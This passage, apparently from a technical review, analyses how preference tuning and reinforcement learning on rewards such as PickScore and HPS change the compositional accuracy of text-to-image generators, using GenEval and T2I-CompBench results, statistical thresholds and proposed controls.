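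If over-optimisation is causing a decline in compositional accuracy, the decline should begin at roughly the same level of reward in repeated runs. A decline seen in a single run could be a bad stretch of training that another run would avoid.

The last requirement is to confirm the result with human raters or a held-out metric, meaning one that was not a training reward. GenEval is held out when the training reward is PickScore, but tuning can change the errors that GenEval's object detector makes, so its scores still need to be checked against human ratings or a different kind of metric.

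Liu and colleagues used held-out metrics to look for the opposite problem, in which training on composition damages image quality. When they trained SD3.5-Medium on GenEval's own checks without a KL penalty, its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but its score from DeQA, a model that rates image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Measuring GenEval alone would have missed this drop in quality.

A held-out metric can also fail to show the damage if it is too similar to the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, none of their held-out quality and preference scores fell below the base model's, which they think is because PickScore overlaps with those metrics. Yet this was the run in which different seeds produced nearly identical images. A useful check on a preference reward therefore needs to measure something the reward doesn't, such as the number of objects.

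Human raters should judge correctness and preference separately. If they prefer images from later checkpoints even though those images are less accurate, the drop in accuracy reflects a conflict between taste and composition. If they prefer images from the checkpoint where accuracy peaked, the run is over-optimised.

### Controls

Controls help identify what caused the loss of compositional accuracy. Each one changes one part of the training and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

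The first control is supervised tuning on the same images. Preference pairs contain thousands of images from other generators, and those images may show poor composition. Training on only the preferred images, without comparing them to the rejected ones, shows how much of a loss comes from the images. In Xu and colleagues' tables, a version of SDXL tuned this way scores 0.546 on GenEval, 3.2 points below untuned SDXL, while the weaker SD-1.5 gains 5.0 points from the same kind of tuning. This is probably because the preferred images show better composition than SD-1.5 can produce but worse than SDXL can. If a preference-tuned SDXL lost three points, this control would therefore make the images a likelier cause than the preferences.

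The second control trains on an unrelated reward for the same number of steps, because long training changes a generator's weights a great deal and some of that change may be harmful whatever the goal. The reward could be random numbers. These should not push the generator in any consistent direction away from the base model, so any loss must come from the training process. The weights still move, because Flow-GRPO rescales scores within each group, which turns even meaningless scores into full-size updates. For preference pairs, a coin toss can decide which image counts as preferred.

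Something close to this control already exists for Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a version of SD3.5-Medium for about 2,000 steps to write legible text in its images. Zheng and colleagues tested the released checkpoint on GenEval and got 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the guided base model. So 2,000 steps of this kind of training don't necessarily harm composition. This control is imperfect because writing the requested words is also a form of following the prompt, and because the PickScore checkpoint had about 4,000 steps of training.

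The third control is the same run with a stronger KL penalty. A penalised run learns more slowly, so after the same number of steps it may look less damaged only because it has learned less. A fair comparison uses checkpoints with equal reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's checks, they reached 0.95 with and without the penalty, though it took longer with it. The DeQA score was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without, so most of the damage to quality was avoidable.

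The same comparison would work for a preference reward. If a stronger penalty restores compositional accuracy at the same reward, the loss came from unnecessary movement away from the base model. If the loss remains, the reward probably gives higher scores to images with wrong counts or positions, and a different reward is more likely to help than a stronger penalty.

### From pattern to verdict

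The table assumes four images per prompt unless it says otherwise. "Accuracy" means compositional accuracy.

| Observed pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tuned model scores less than 2.3 points below its base, or less than 4.5 with one image per prompt | No detectable change, though a small loss is still possible |
| The gap is larger, but the base model's score comes from another paper | No verdict until someone scores both models in the same run |
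| One category falls past its threshold, and nobody had named it in advance | Possibly chance; test that category again with fresh noise |
| The automatic score falls, but a large enough human count finds no loss | Probably an error of the judge |
| One checkpoint is less accurate than a base model scored in the same run | This checkpoint is worse; the method may not be |
| Accuracy falls in several runs, and equally after supervised tuning on the same images | The training images are the likely cause |
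| Accuracy falls in several runs, and equally with an unrelated reward | The training process is the likely cause |
| The reward and accuracy fall together | Unstable training |
| Accuracy falls from the start while the reward rises, and the controls show no loss | The reward conflicts with composition on this base model |
| The reward keeps rising, accuracy peaks and then falls in repeated runs, and people prefer the later images | A conflict between taste and composition |
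| The reward keeps rising, accuracy peaks and then falls in repeated runs, and people prefer the images from the peak | Over-optimisation |

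## What tuning on preference pairs does to compositional scores

Xu and colleagues, who developed ToPO, compared an unusually wide range of methods that learn from preference pairs. They ran GenEval and T2I-CompBench on released checkpoints and the untuned base models, using the same prompts and sampling settings for all models that shared a base. Most of the tuned models were trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of web users' image preferences that was also used to train PickScore.

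The comparison covers three methods besides Diffusion-DPO, ToPO and supervised tuning on the winning images. KTO treats each image separately instead of in pairs. InPO first finds the noise that would have led to each image. MaPO omits the frozen copy of the base model that Diffusion-DPO uses.

| Base | Method | GenEval | Change, in points | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
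| SD-1.5 | None | 0.438 | | 0.339 | 20.54 | 0.247 | 0.074 |
| SD-1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.459 | +2.1 | 0.352 | 20.95 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
| SD-1.5 | Supervised tuning | 0.488 | +5.0 | 0.387 | 21.18 | 0.282 | 0.642 |
| SD-1.5 | KTO | 0.488 | +5.0 | 0.389 | 21.11 | 0.281 | 0.618 |
| SD-1.5 | InPO | 0.493 | +5.5 | 0.398 | 21.41 | 0.287 | 0.748 |
| SD-1.5 | ToPO | 0.509 | +7.1 | 0.412 | 21.54 | 0.290 | 0.812 |
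| SDXL | None | 0.578 | | 0.453 | 21.87 | 0.287 | 0.744 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.592 | +1.3 | 0.497 | 22.26 | 0.301 | 0.934 |
| SDXL | Supervised tuning | 0.546 | −3.2 | 0.444 | 21.48 | 0.283 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | InPO | 0.583 | +0.4 | 0.473 | 22.21 | 0.304 | 0.955 |
| SDXL | MaPO | 0.569 | −1.0 | 0.469 | 21.95 | 0.296 | 0.866 |
| SDXL | ToPO | 0.617 | +3.9 | 0.498 | 22.27 | 0.314 | 1.032 |

On SD-1.5, every method raised the GenEval score. Diffusion-DPO's gain is about equal to the 2.1-point threshold for that model, and the other four gains are well above it. On SDXL, only ToPO's gain and the loss from supervised tuning exceed the 2.3-point threshold. MaPO's 1.0-point drop could be due to chance. Diffusion-DPO's position score fell from 51 correct images out of 400 to 43. That 2.0-point drop could also be due to chance, because the threshold for that category is 4.9 points.

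The same formula gives an upper limit on the chance error of T2I-CompBench scores. These scores aren't shares of correct images, but a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a pass-or-fail result with the same average. Xu and colleagues made ten images per prompt on SD-1.5 and five on SDXL, for 300 prompts in each of six categories. The threshold for the average is therefore at most 0.010 on SD-1.5 and 0.014 on SDXL. Every method passes the threshold on SD-1.5, and every method except supervised tuning passes it on SDXL. MaPO gained 0.016 on SDXL, so its lower GenEval score is poor evidence of a loss.

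### The loss from supervised tuning

Supervised tuning on SDXL produces the only clear loss in the table. The score falls by 3.2 points, which exceeds even the stricter threshold of about 3.0 that corrects for making five comparisons on SDXL. Almost all of the fall comes from three categories: two objects (from 315 correct images to 288, out of 396), counting (from 134 to 114, out of 320) and attribute binding (from 106 to 85, out of 400).

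Over-optimisation doesn't explain this loss, because PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward fell along with composition.

The more likely explanation, suggested in the previous section, is that the winning images are worse than SDXL's own. Pick-a-Pic contains many images from older generators, and a winner only had to be preferred to the image it was paired with. If supervised tuning makes a generator's output more like its training images, it should improve a weak generator, harm a strong one and make the two more alike.

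The scores fit this prediction closely. Before tuning, SDXL's ImageReward score was 0.744 and SD-1.5's was 0.074. After tuning, they were 0.647 and 0.642. HPSv2 scores also converged, to 0.283 and 0.282, and the GenEval gap shrank from 14.1 points to 5.9. A badly chosen learning rate, for example, would not easily explain why two different generators ended up with almost the same preference scores.

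This evidence is still indirect, and it holds only if both checkpoints learned from the same winning images. A direct test would be to tune SDXL the same way on images from a better generator and check whether the loss disappears.

Diffusion-DPO also used Pick-a-Pic, but it raised SDXL's average scores on both benchmarks. This is probably because it learns from the difference between two images, so faults that both images share have less influence.

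### What ToPO changes, and how far to trust its lead

ToPO keeps Diffusion-DPO's loss but no longer weights every location and denoising step equally. It adds the same noise to both images in a pair, at four noise levels, and uses the frozen base model to remove it. Where the base model's errors on the two images differ a lot, the images themselves must differ, so ToPO gives those locations and steps more weight.

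Two images generated from the same prompt differ almost everywhere, including in details the prompt doesn't mention. ToPO therefore also uses cross-attention, the part of the network that links each word of the prompt to regions of the image. It gives more weight to a difference in the region linked to "red" and less to a difference in the wallpaper. The loss also includes a smaller term that uses a blend of the two images as a common reference point.

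The word-based weighting seems to work only for attributes. In a test with 60 cases per type, words for colours, textures and shapes received 40%, 31% and 26% more weight than other words. Words for counts received 6% less and words for positions 8% less, but neither difference is statistically significant. The weighting would therefore do little to help a generator draw the right number of cups when the prompt asks for three.

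ToPO's 3.9-point gain on SDXL is stronger evidence than its gain on SD-1.5, because training on SDXL started from the base model, whereas training on SD-1.5 started from the supervised checkpoint. ToPO leads Diffusion-DPO by 2.5 points on SDXL, which is barely above the yardstick for comparing two fixed checkpoints and too small to rank the methods if scores vary at all between training runs.

The ablations on SD-1.5 offer some support for the weighting. GenEval was 0.471 with equal weights everywhere and 0.509 with the full method. But when Xu and colleagues shuffled the weights to random places, the score was 0.493, and the difference between that and the full method could be due to chance. The ablations therefore don't establish that putting the weights in the right places helps. The full method also had the best counting score of the eleven versions, 0.497 against an average of 0.436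 for the other ten. If the group chose its settings partly by these scores, some of that lead is due to chance.

The ablations by Xu and colleagues give only weak evidence of a trade-off between preference scores and compositional accuracy. When they halved β from 2,000 to 1,000, which lets the generator move further from its starting point, ImageReward rose from 0.812 to 0.856 and GenEval fell from 0.509 to 0.490. But each figure comes from a single run, and the 1.9-point fall in GenEval could be due to chance. PickScore, another preference score, also fell. When β was lowered further to 500, ImageReward dropped to 0.804 and GenEval was almost unchanged at 0.489.

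Xu and colleagues' matched runs of ToPO and Diffusion-DPO on SD-1.5 may not have started from the same checkpoint. Both were supposed to start from the supervised checkpoint, which has an ImageReward score of 0.642. Yet the Diffusion-DPO runs ended at 0.250 on average, exactly the score of the released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint. The ablation with equal weights, which differs from Diffusion-DPO only by adding the blended-image term, reached 0.769. That term can't explain the gap, because removing it from full ToPO lowered ImageReward by only 0.005. Until someone confirms where the Diffusion-DPO runs started, the matched comparison on SD-1.5 is weak evidence for ToPO.

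### What raters saw

Xu and colleagues also ran a blind study on SDXL with 16 raters and 300 prompts. Raters compared two images made from the same seed, one from ToPO and the other from either the base model or Diffusion-DPO, and could declare a tie. The table shows how often they chose ToPO.

| Question | Against SDXL | Against Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 66.0% | 63.3% |
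| Visual appeal | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Prompt faithfulness | 67.3% | 65.3% |

Each of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 300, which suggests one verdict per prompt. If so, the 95% interval for faithfulness against Diffusion-DPO is about 60% to 71%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that raters were judging composition. They gave a single answer about overall faithfulness, and most of them also found the same images more attractive. The appendix section that should describe the study covers only the automatic benchmarks, so the kinds of prompts and the exact question are unknown.

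Other studies show that people's judgments of prompt alignment can differ from compositional scores. Liang and colleagues asked ten people to compare SPO, their method, with Diffusion-DPO. The two were about level on prompt alignment, with SPO perhaps slightly ahead, but Diffusion-DPO scored 4.4 points higher on GenEval.

### Diffusion-DPO in other hands

Liang and colleagues also scored Diffusion-DPO on SDXL with GenEval. So did Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, which presents their method, LPO. The table shows both groups' scores, with those of Xu and colleagues in the last row.

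| Sampling settings | SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (Zhang, Da and colleagues) | 49.4 | 57.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 steps, guidance 5.0 (Liang and colleagues) | 53.4 | 59.6 | 6.2 |
| 50 steps, guidance 9.0 (Xu and colleagues) | 57.8 | 59.2 | 1.3 |

The tuned model's score hardly changes from row to row, while the base model's varies by 8.4 points, so the reported gains differ mostly because the base scores differ. Stronger guidance and more steps may give SDXL much of the gain that tuning would otherwise provide, although no one varied these settings one at a time. A developer who already samples SDXL at high guidance can expect a gain near the bottom of this range.

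Liang and colleagues' scores rose in all six categories, with the largest gains in attribute binding (17.8% to 29.5%) and two objects (71.2% to 80.8%). Counting rose from 39.1% to 46.6%. But all three groups probably scored the same released checkpoint, so the table has three measurements of one training run.

Other runs also show gains. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured a gain of 1.2 points on SD-1.5. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) reports Diffusion-DPO results on two newer flow-matching generators, and its category scores imply gains of 1.5 points on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 1.3 on FLUX. No category score fell on either. Each of these gains could be due to chance, but together with the smallest gain on SDXL they average 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, assuming four images per prompt in every case. Diffusion-DPO seems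 to improve composition a little on all four generators. The flow-matching paper's own method, PNAPO, gained about 5 points on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 4 on FLUX.

The training labels help explain why the effect is positive but small. Zhang, Da and colleagues scored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic automatically and found that around 40% of the winning images matched their prompt worse than the losing image did, so the labels favour prompt match only weakly on average. They favour beauty even less, since nearly half of the winners had the lower aesthetic score.

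Cleaner labels appear to give larger gains with the same loss. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, built pairs without human raters. For each prompt, the winner was an image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full text, and the loser was one it made after a program had deleted 40 to 70% of the text. Diffusion-DPO on these pairs raised GenEval from 0.425 to 0.484 and T2I-CompBench from 0.315 to 0.372. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, also report gains on T2I-CompBench from pairs built to differ in composition. These results show that training with this loss can improve composition when the labels carry information about it, but they are not evidence about human preference, because no person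 chose the winners.

Whether a preference method appears to help can depend on the base score a paper reports. For CaPO, another preference method, Kim and colleagues list a GenEval score of 0.710 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, slightly below a base score of 0.712. The PNAPO paper also lists CaPO at 0.71 but gives a base score of 0.68, so CaPO looks neutral in the first paper and helpful in the second. On SDXL, Kim and colleagues report that CaPO gained 6.7 points.

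### Where looks improve and composition may suffer

SPO comes closest to showing the expected trade-off. Zhang, Da and colleagues found that on SD-1.5 it raised PickScore from 20.56 to 21.22 and the aesthetic score from 5.47 to 5.93, while GenEval fell from 42.6 to 40.5. That 2.1-point drop is just within what chance could produce. On T2I-CompBench++, scores rose for colour and shape but fell for texture, counting and depth. On SDXL, SPO's GenEval score rose slightly in both papers that measured it, by 1.8 and 1.1 points. SPO may therefore slightly reduce compositional accuracy on SD-1.5, but it is unlikely to do so in general.

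SPO compares half-finished images that share a layout and skips the earliest quarter of the denoising process, which would explain why it improves composition so little. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested the importance of those early steps with LPO, which also compares half-finished images but can judge very noisy ones because its reward model is a diffusion model. SD-1.5 scored 48.3 on GenEval when trained only on the earliest steps, almost the same as when trained on all of them. It scored 40.1 when trained only on the last fifth, about 2.5 points below the base model. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score also fell in that run, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off between preference and composition.

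Zhang, Da and colleagues provide a better test of beauty against composition in how they filtered the preference pairs for LPO's reward model. Each filter required the winning image to match its prompt at least as well as the losing one, but the filters differed in how much uglier the winner could be.

| Largest allowed deficit in aesthetic score | Pairs left | Aesthetic score after tuning | GenEval after tuning |
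|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 |
| No filter at all | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 |

Tuning with the strictest beauty filter gave the prettiest images, but the generator scored 2.6 points lower on GenEval than with the middle filter, slightly more than chance would explain. The strictest filter also left the fewest pairs, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the generator scored 3.2 points above untuned SD-1.5.

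Changing β in LPO gave similar results. GenEval was 43.9 at β = 5,000, where the generator stays closest to its base model, and about 48.4 at both 1,000 and 500. At β = 20, GenEval was 47.0, while HPSv2.1 was at its highest. The drop in GenEval could be the start of over-optimisation, but a difference of 1.5 points is too small to establish that.

The largest loss in any of these papers came when Zhang, Da and colleagues tuned SDXL with a reward model built on SD-1.5. Both models work on compressed images but compress them differently, so the reward model was scoring data unlike anything it had been trained on. SDXL's GenEval score fell from 49.4 to 40.9, far more than chance would explain. The same reward model raised the score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which compresses images the way SD-1.5 does, from 48.6 to 56.0.

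This mismatch is easy to avoid, so the drop in GenEval score is weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning. It is more useful as a warning that preference scores can miss a loss of compositional accuracy. On the damaged SDXL, HPSv2 rose from 27.06 to 27.10, HPSv2.1 from 26.05 to 26.69 and the aesthetic score from 5.92 to 5.95. A developer who checked only these three scores would have seen a slight improvement, even though the generator had lost more than a sixth of its GenEval score.

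Longer training is a separate risk. *Diffusion-SDPO* shows sample images from a Diffusion-DPO run becoming oversaturated or distorted as training goes on. Developers chose when to stop training the checkpoints they released, so those checkpoints' scores can't show what happens to composition with further training.

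## What reinforcement learning on a preference reward does to compositional scores

A generator trained on a fixed dataset of preference pairs gets the same winners and losers however far it has moved from its base model. In reinforcement learning, the generator instead makes its own training images, and a reward model scores each batch. The reward can keep rising for thousands of steps, and the generator may produce kinds of images that no annotator ever compared. Published results on composition are mixed. Of two runs that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, one raised the GenEval score by 4 points and the other lowered it by 9.

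### How Flow-GRPO updates the generator

Flow-GRPO standardises each image's reward within a group of images generated from the same prompt. Liu and colleagues use groups of 24. The standardised reward, called the advantage A, applies equally to every part of the image and every step in generating it.

Standardising divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns even slight differences between images into a full-size training signal. If all 24 images show the three cups that the prompt specifies, that signal reflects only differences in looks, such as the glaze. The model learns to count from the group only if some images have the wrong number of cups and PickScore tends to score those lower. Many prompts don't train counting, and the examples that Liu and colleagues show for this task, such as "a woman on top of a horse", rarely specify an exact count.

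The update then changes how likely each step is. Because Flow-GRPO adds random noise at every step, the next half-finished image comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on what the network predicts, and the program can calculate how probable the step was. Let r be the step's probability under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that made the image. Training maximises the average, over images and steps, of

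min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

where "clip" moves r to the nearest value inside the range. For an image with an advantage of 1.41, the first term grows until r reaches 1 + ε and then stays flat, so training gains nothing by making the step likelier still. For an image with an advantage of −1.41, the gain stops when r has fallen to 1 − ε. The clipping is there to stop a single batch from moving the network too far.

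The KL term keeps the tuned network close to the base model. Both networks' steps have Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between their predictions. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for PickScore and to 0.04 for their other two rewards, GenEval's own checks and text rendering, so the PickScore model was penalized least for a given departure from the base model.

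Zheng and colleagues derive a simpler description of the update when the images come from the current network. At each step, the program multiplies the random noise it added by the image's advantage and averages the results over the group. Training then shifts the network's prediction so that the next step moves towards the noise that led to high-scoring images and away from the noise that led to low-scoring ones. If the noise added at an early step produced both a fourth cup and a beautiful table, and the image scored well, the network learns to repeat both.

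The clipping doesn't work as well here as it does in language models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace the problem to the Gaussian steps. Let Δ be the difference between the old and new predictions for the next image, z the random noise, σ its strength and h the length of the step. Then

log r = −‖Δ‖² / (2σ²h) − (Δ · z) / (σ√h)

The noise averages to zero, leaving the first term, which is never positive. The ratios therefore tend to sit below 1, and steps from high-scoring images rarely reach the upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, no ratio passed the upper limit at any step, even with ε set to only 0.0001. Some ratios passed the lower limit, but only at the last step. In practice, only the KL penalty restrains the push towards high-scoring images, and Wang and colleagues trained without one.

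They also found that the size of the update varies about twentyfold between steps and is largest near the end, when little noise is left. Since generators mostly settle the number and position of objects early and add texture late, Flow-GRPO probably changes texture more than layout. But the early steps almost never reach either limit, so a long training run can still change the layout a lot.

### Earlier ways of following a reward

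ReFL and DRaFT, the older methods that use the reward model's gradient, can change composition less. Zheng and colleagues point out that high memory use and exploding gradients confine such methods to the low-noise steps, by which time the number of objects in the picture is already set. The reported damage was mostly to variety and style. According to Hong and colleagues, DRaFT's developers saw tuned models lose diversity and develop visual patterns specific to each reward.

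Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, whose over-optimised images had excess detail and noise, suspected that gradient methods are more prone to over-optimisation because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. They used reinforcement learning instead, with ImageReward for preference, the UniDet detector for composition and a third reward for diversity. But the two approaches may differ less than they thought. Zheng and colleagues argue that Flow-GRPO's update also estimates the reward's gradient, using samples instead of calculating it directly. If they are right, reinforcement learning follows a noisier version of the same gradient, and over-optimisation may come more slowly but be no less likely in the end.

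ReNO's search for a better starting noise affects one image at a time, so it can't show what long training does.

### Two PickScore runs on the same base model

Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore for 1,020 steps. Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoints that Liu and colleagues had released, including one trained for about 4,000 steps. The table compares each tuned model's scores with the same team's scores for the base model. UnifiedReward is a multimodal language model trained to rate images.

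| Measure | Base, as scored by Wang and colleagues | After 1,020 steps | Base, as scored by Zheng and colleagues | After about 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2 or HPSv2.1 | 0.293 | 0.329 | 0.279 | 0.316 |
| ImageReward | 1.06 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.31 | 3.46 | 3.03 | 3.37 |
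| Aesthetic score | | | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| CLIPScore | | | 0.285 | 0.280 |

The two teams computed the preference scores on different prompts, so those rows are comparable only within each team's results. Both teams used the GenEval test prompts that came with Flow-GRPO.

The 4,000-step model is almost certainly the one trained on PickScore, because its PickScore is a full point above those of the other two released checkpoints (22.51 and 22.41). It was probably also trained with the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues measured its aesthetic score at 5.90 and its ImageReward at 1.29, close to the 5.92 and 1.28 that Liu and colleagues report for their PickScore model with the penalty. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues report 6.15 and 1.24.

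With four images per prompt, chance could explain a difference of up to 2.4 points for this base model, and both changes are larger. If either team made only one image per prompt, that limit would be about 4.9 points, so chance could explain the gain but not the much larger loss.

Together, the results resemble the rise and later fall in the invented example, where tuning first removes plain mistakes and later increases the number of striking ones. Preference scores rise in both runs, as expected with over-optimisation.

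But different teams trained the two models, probably with different KL settings, and each is a single run, so they are not points on one curve. The KL penalty is supposed to limit this kind of damage, yet the model that probably had it is the one that got worse, which makes the results harder to explain.

The rewards don't fit a single curve well either. Wang and colleagues' run raised PickScore by 1.6 on their test prompts, and Liu and colleagues report almost the same gain for their model with the penalty, from 21.72 to 23.31. The two models' GenEval scores are 13 points apart, though they should be similar if compositional accuracy depended only on how far the reward rose. The longer run may have kept changing the generator after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Only a single run with GenEval scores at regular intervals could show this. Wang and colleagues do plot their runs over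 time, but the other score they track is meant to measure image quality, so it could miss a loss of composition.

The sampling settings may also have contributed. Zheng and colleagues seem to have used guidance when testing the released checkpoints, as with the base model that scored 0.63, and the tuned model might have done better with less guidance.

### How much of the nine-point loss could be the judge's

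GenEval's detector may fail more correct images after tuning changes how they look. Suppose it passes 90% of the base model's correct images and 10% of the wrong ones. A score of 0.63 then means that about 66% of the images are correct. For the score to fall to 0.54 with no change in accuracy, the detector would have to pass only about 76% of the tuned model's correct images.

A shift of that size is plausible. Bhatnagar found an 11-point gap between two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a gap that large would account for about seven of the nine points here. However, that gap came from a model trained on GenEval's checks, which made objects easier to detect. It shows how large such an error can be, but not its direction after training on PickScore.

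Other scores in the table don't settle the matter. CLIPScore fell slightly, which suggests a somewhat worse match to the prompt, but it is a poor measure of composition. Text accuracy, which measures how well the generator writes the requested words, rose from 0.59 to 0.68 even though the score for requested objects fell, so the generator had not stopped following prompts in general.

Neither team breaks the tuned models' scores down by category. If the loss is real, it almost certainly affects several kinds of prompt. Counting alone is unlikely to explain it, because the base model gets only 50% of the counting images right. Even if the tuned model got none right, the overall score would drop by only 8.3 points.

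The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' gain. A PickScore model that draws objects more clearly could pass more often without being more accurate. Their human study can't rule this out, because it covered models trained on GenEval and on text rendering but not the PickScore model.

### A reward for writing text can do the same harm

Text rendering is the closest available match to the control with an unrelated reward. Its reward compares the words in the image with the words requested in the prompt, and does not measure beauty. The table lists the GenEval results for both rewards. All the runs used Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, except the last, which used DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev.

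| Training reward | Steps | KL penalty | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1,020 | No | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| PickScore, released checkpoint | About 4,000 | Probably | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Text rendering | 480 | No | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Text rendering, released checkpoint | About 2,000 | Probably | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Text rendering, FLUX.1-dev | 540 | No | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The 0.52 may be a misprint. In the next row of their table, Wang and colleagues give their own method a score of 0.65 and call this an improvement of 0.07, which would make the Flow-GRPO score 0.58. The loss would then be 5 points instead of 11, still about twice the threshold for four images per prompt.

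So a reward unrelated to human preference can lower compositional accuracy about as much as PickScore seems to have. A drop after reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't show that human preference conflicts with compositional accuracy.

The cause is easier to see when a model is trained to render text. Wang and colleagues show images in which the lettering takes up more of the picture as training proceeds, until the model focuses on correct text and the surrounding scene collapses. In the same run, HPSv2 fell from 0.293 to 0.274 and ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.82. This generator got worse at nearly everything except the task it was trained on, whereas the PickScore model with the low GenEval score improved on every preference measure.

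The number of training steps explains little of the difference between these runs. Training on text for 480 steps clearly did harm, while the released text model, trained for about 2,000 steps, scored slightly higher than its base. The KL penalty is a plausible reason for that difference. Zheng and colleagues' scores for the released text model match those Liu and colleagues report for training with the penalty (an ImageReward of 0.95 in both), not without it (0.58).

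However, the penalty can't explain the PickScore results, because the model that was probably trained with it did worse. Training without the penalty wasn't always harmful either, since it raised FLUX.1-dev's text accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90 with no change in its GenEval score. The safest reading of the five results is that reinforcement learning on a single reward can change compositional scores by several points in either direction, and that the choice of reward doesn't predict the direction.

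### Janus-Pro trained on HPS

Hong and colleagues followed several measures throughout training, which makes their study the closest of these to a direct test. They trained Janus-Pro, the generator that builds an image from tokens, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B). Each run had about 3,000 steps and one of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference model.
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in the prompt.
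- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training the 1B model on HPS raised the HPS reward and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved the match to the prompt by both measures but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a rating of image quality. Results for the 7B model were similar.

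This is the pattern the trade-off would produce, and it appears in the scores from two different kinds of judge. Vivid colours might cause errors in a detector, but they are less likely to cause the same errors in a language model. Still, no person counted the objects, and Hong and colleagues did not run GenEval. A third measure of prompt match, VQAScore, showed no consistent upward trend under any reward.

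The result is also better evidence about HPS than about human preference. When the model trained on HPS, PickScore and UnifiedReward, which are also meant to measure human preference, did not rise consistently. If people preferred the new images, those scores should have risen too, so part of the gain in HPS probably came from exploiting that one reward model. In the PickScore runs on Stable Diffusion, by contrast, every other preference score rose with the reward.

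Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 steps of the 1B model's HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. During those steps the reward rose while the match to objects fell, which could be over-optimisation, but the later collapse looks more like unstable training.

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains on both, but the bias towards HPS remained, and the images still looked unrealistic and saturated.

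### The same models on other benchmarks

The finished models did better than the training curves suggest. Hong and colleagues tested them on WISE, where GPT-4o rates how consistent an image is with its prompt, and on LMM4LMM, where a fine-tuned model rates how well the image matches the text. Both scores run from 0 to 1 in the table. ArtifactReward is an extra reward that Hong and colleagues designed.

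| Training reward | WISE consistency, 1B | WISE consistency, 7B | LMM4LMM correspondence, 1B | LMM4LMM correspondence, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.4340 | 0.5058 | 0.5416 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4160 | 0.5067 | 0.5205 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4445 | 0.5371 | 0.5570 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4420 | 0.5418 | 0.5561 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3185 | 0.4780 | 0.5368 | 0.5540 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.4255 | 0.5089 | 0.5278 |

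On WISE, training the 1B model on HPS raised consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, slightly more than training on the object detector did. The same training lowered the 7B model's score from 0.434 to 0.416. Every WISE consistency score is a multiple of 0.0005, which is consistent with GPT-4o having graded 1,000 images as 0, 1 or 2. If so, chance could explain a difference of at most about 0.039 for the 1B model and 0.043 for the 7B model, so the rise is probably real, but the fall could be due to chance.

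WISE mainly tests whether the generator knows what the prompt refers to and can draw it recognisably, which is not composition in the sense used here. One of its prompts is "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes, but any number of them in any position will satisfy it. A model that draws better-looking objects could therefore gain on WISE and still draw the wrong number of them more often. The rise in consistency doesn't contradict the falling detector score, but it rules out the idea that HPS training made the small model worse at following prompts generally.

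LMM4LMM shows a similar difference between the two sizes. HPS training left the 1B model's correspondence almost unchanged but lowered the 7B model's by 0.021. Both rewards for prompt match raised correspondence at both sizes. The larger model follows prompts much better before this training, with a GenEval score of 0.80 as listed by Liu and colleagues, so it has more accuracy to lose. The covariance argument allows for this difference, because the same reward can help a weak generator and harm a strong one.

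The combined reward had the highest consistency in the table for the 7B model, well above HPS alone. It scored 0.044 higher than the untuned model, which is about as large a difference as chance could produce.

### What over-optimised images look like

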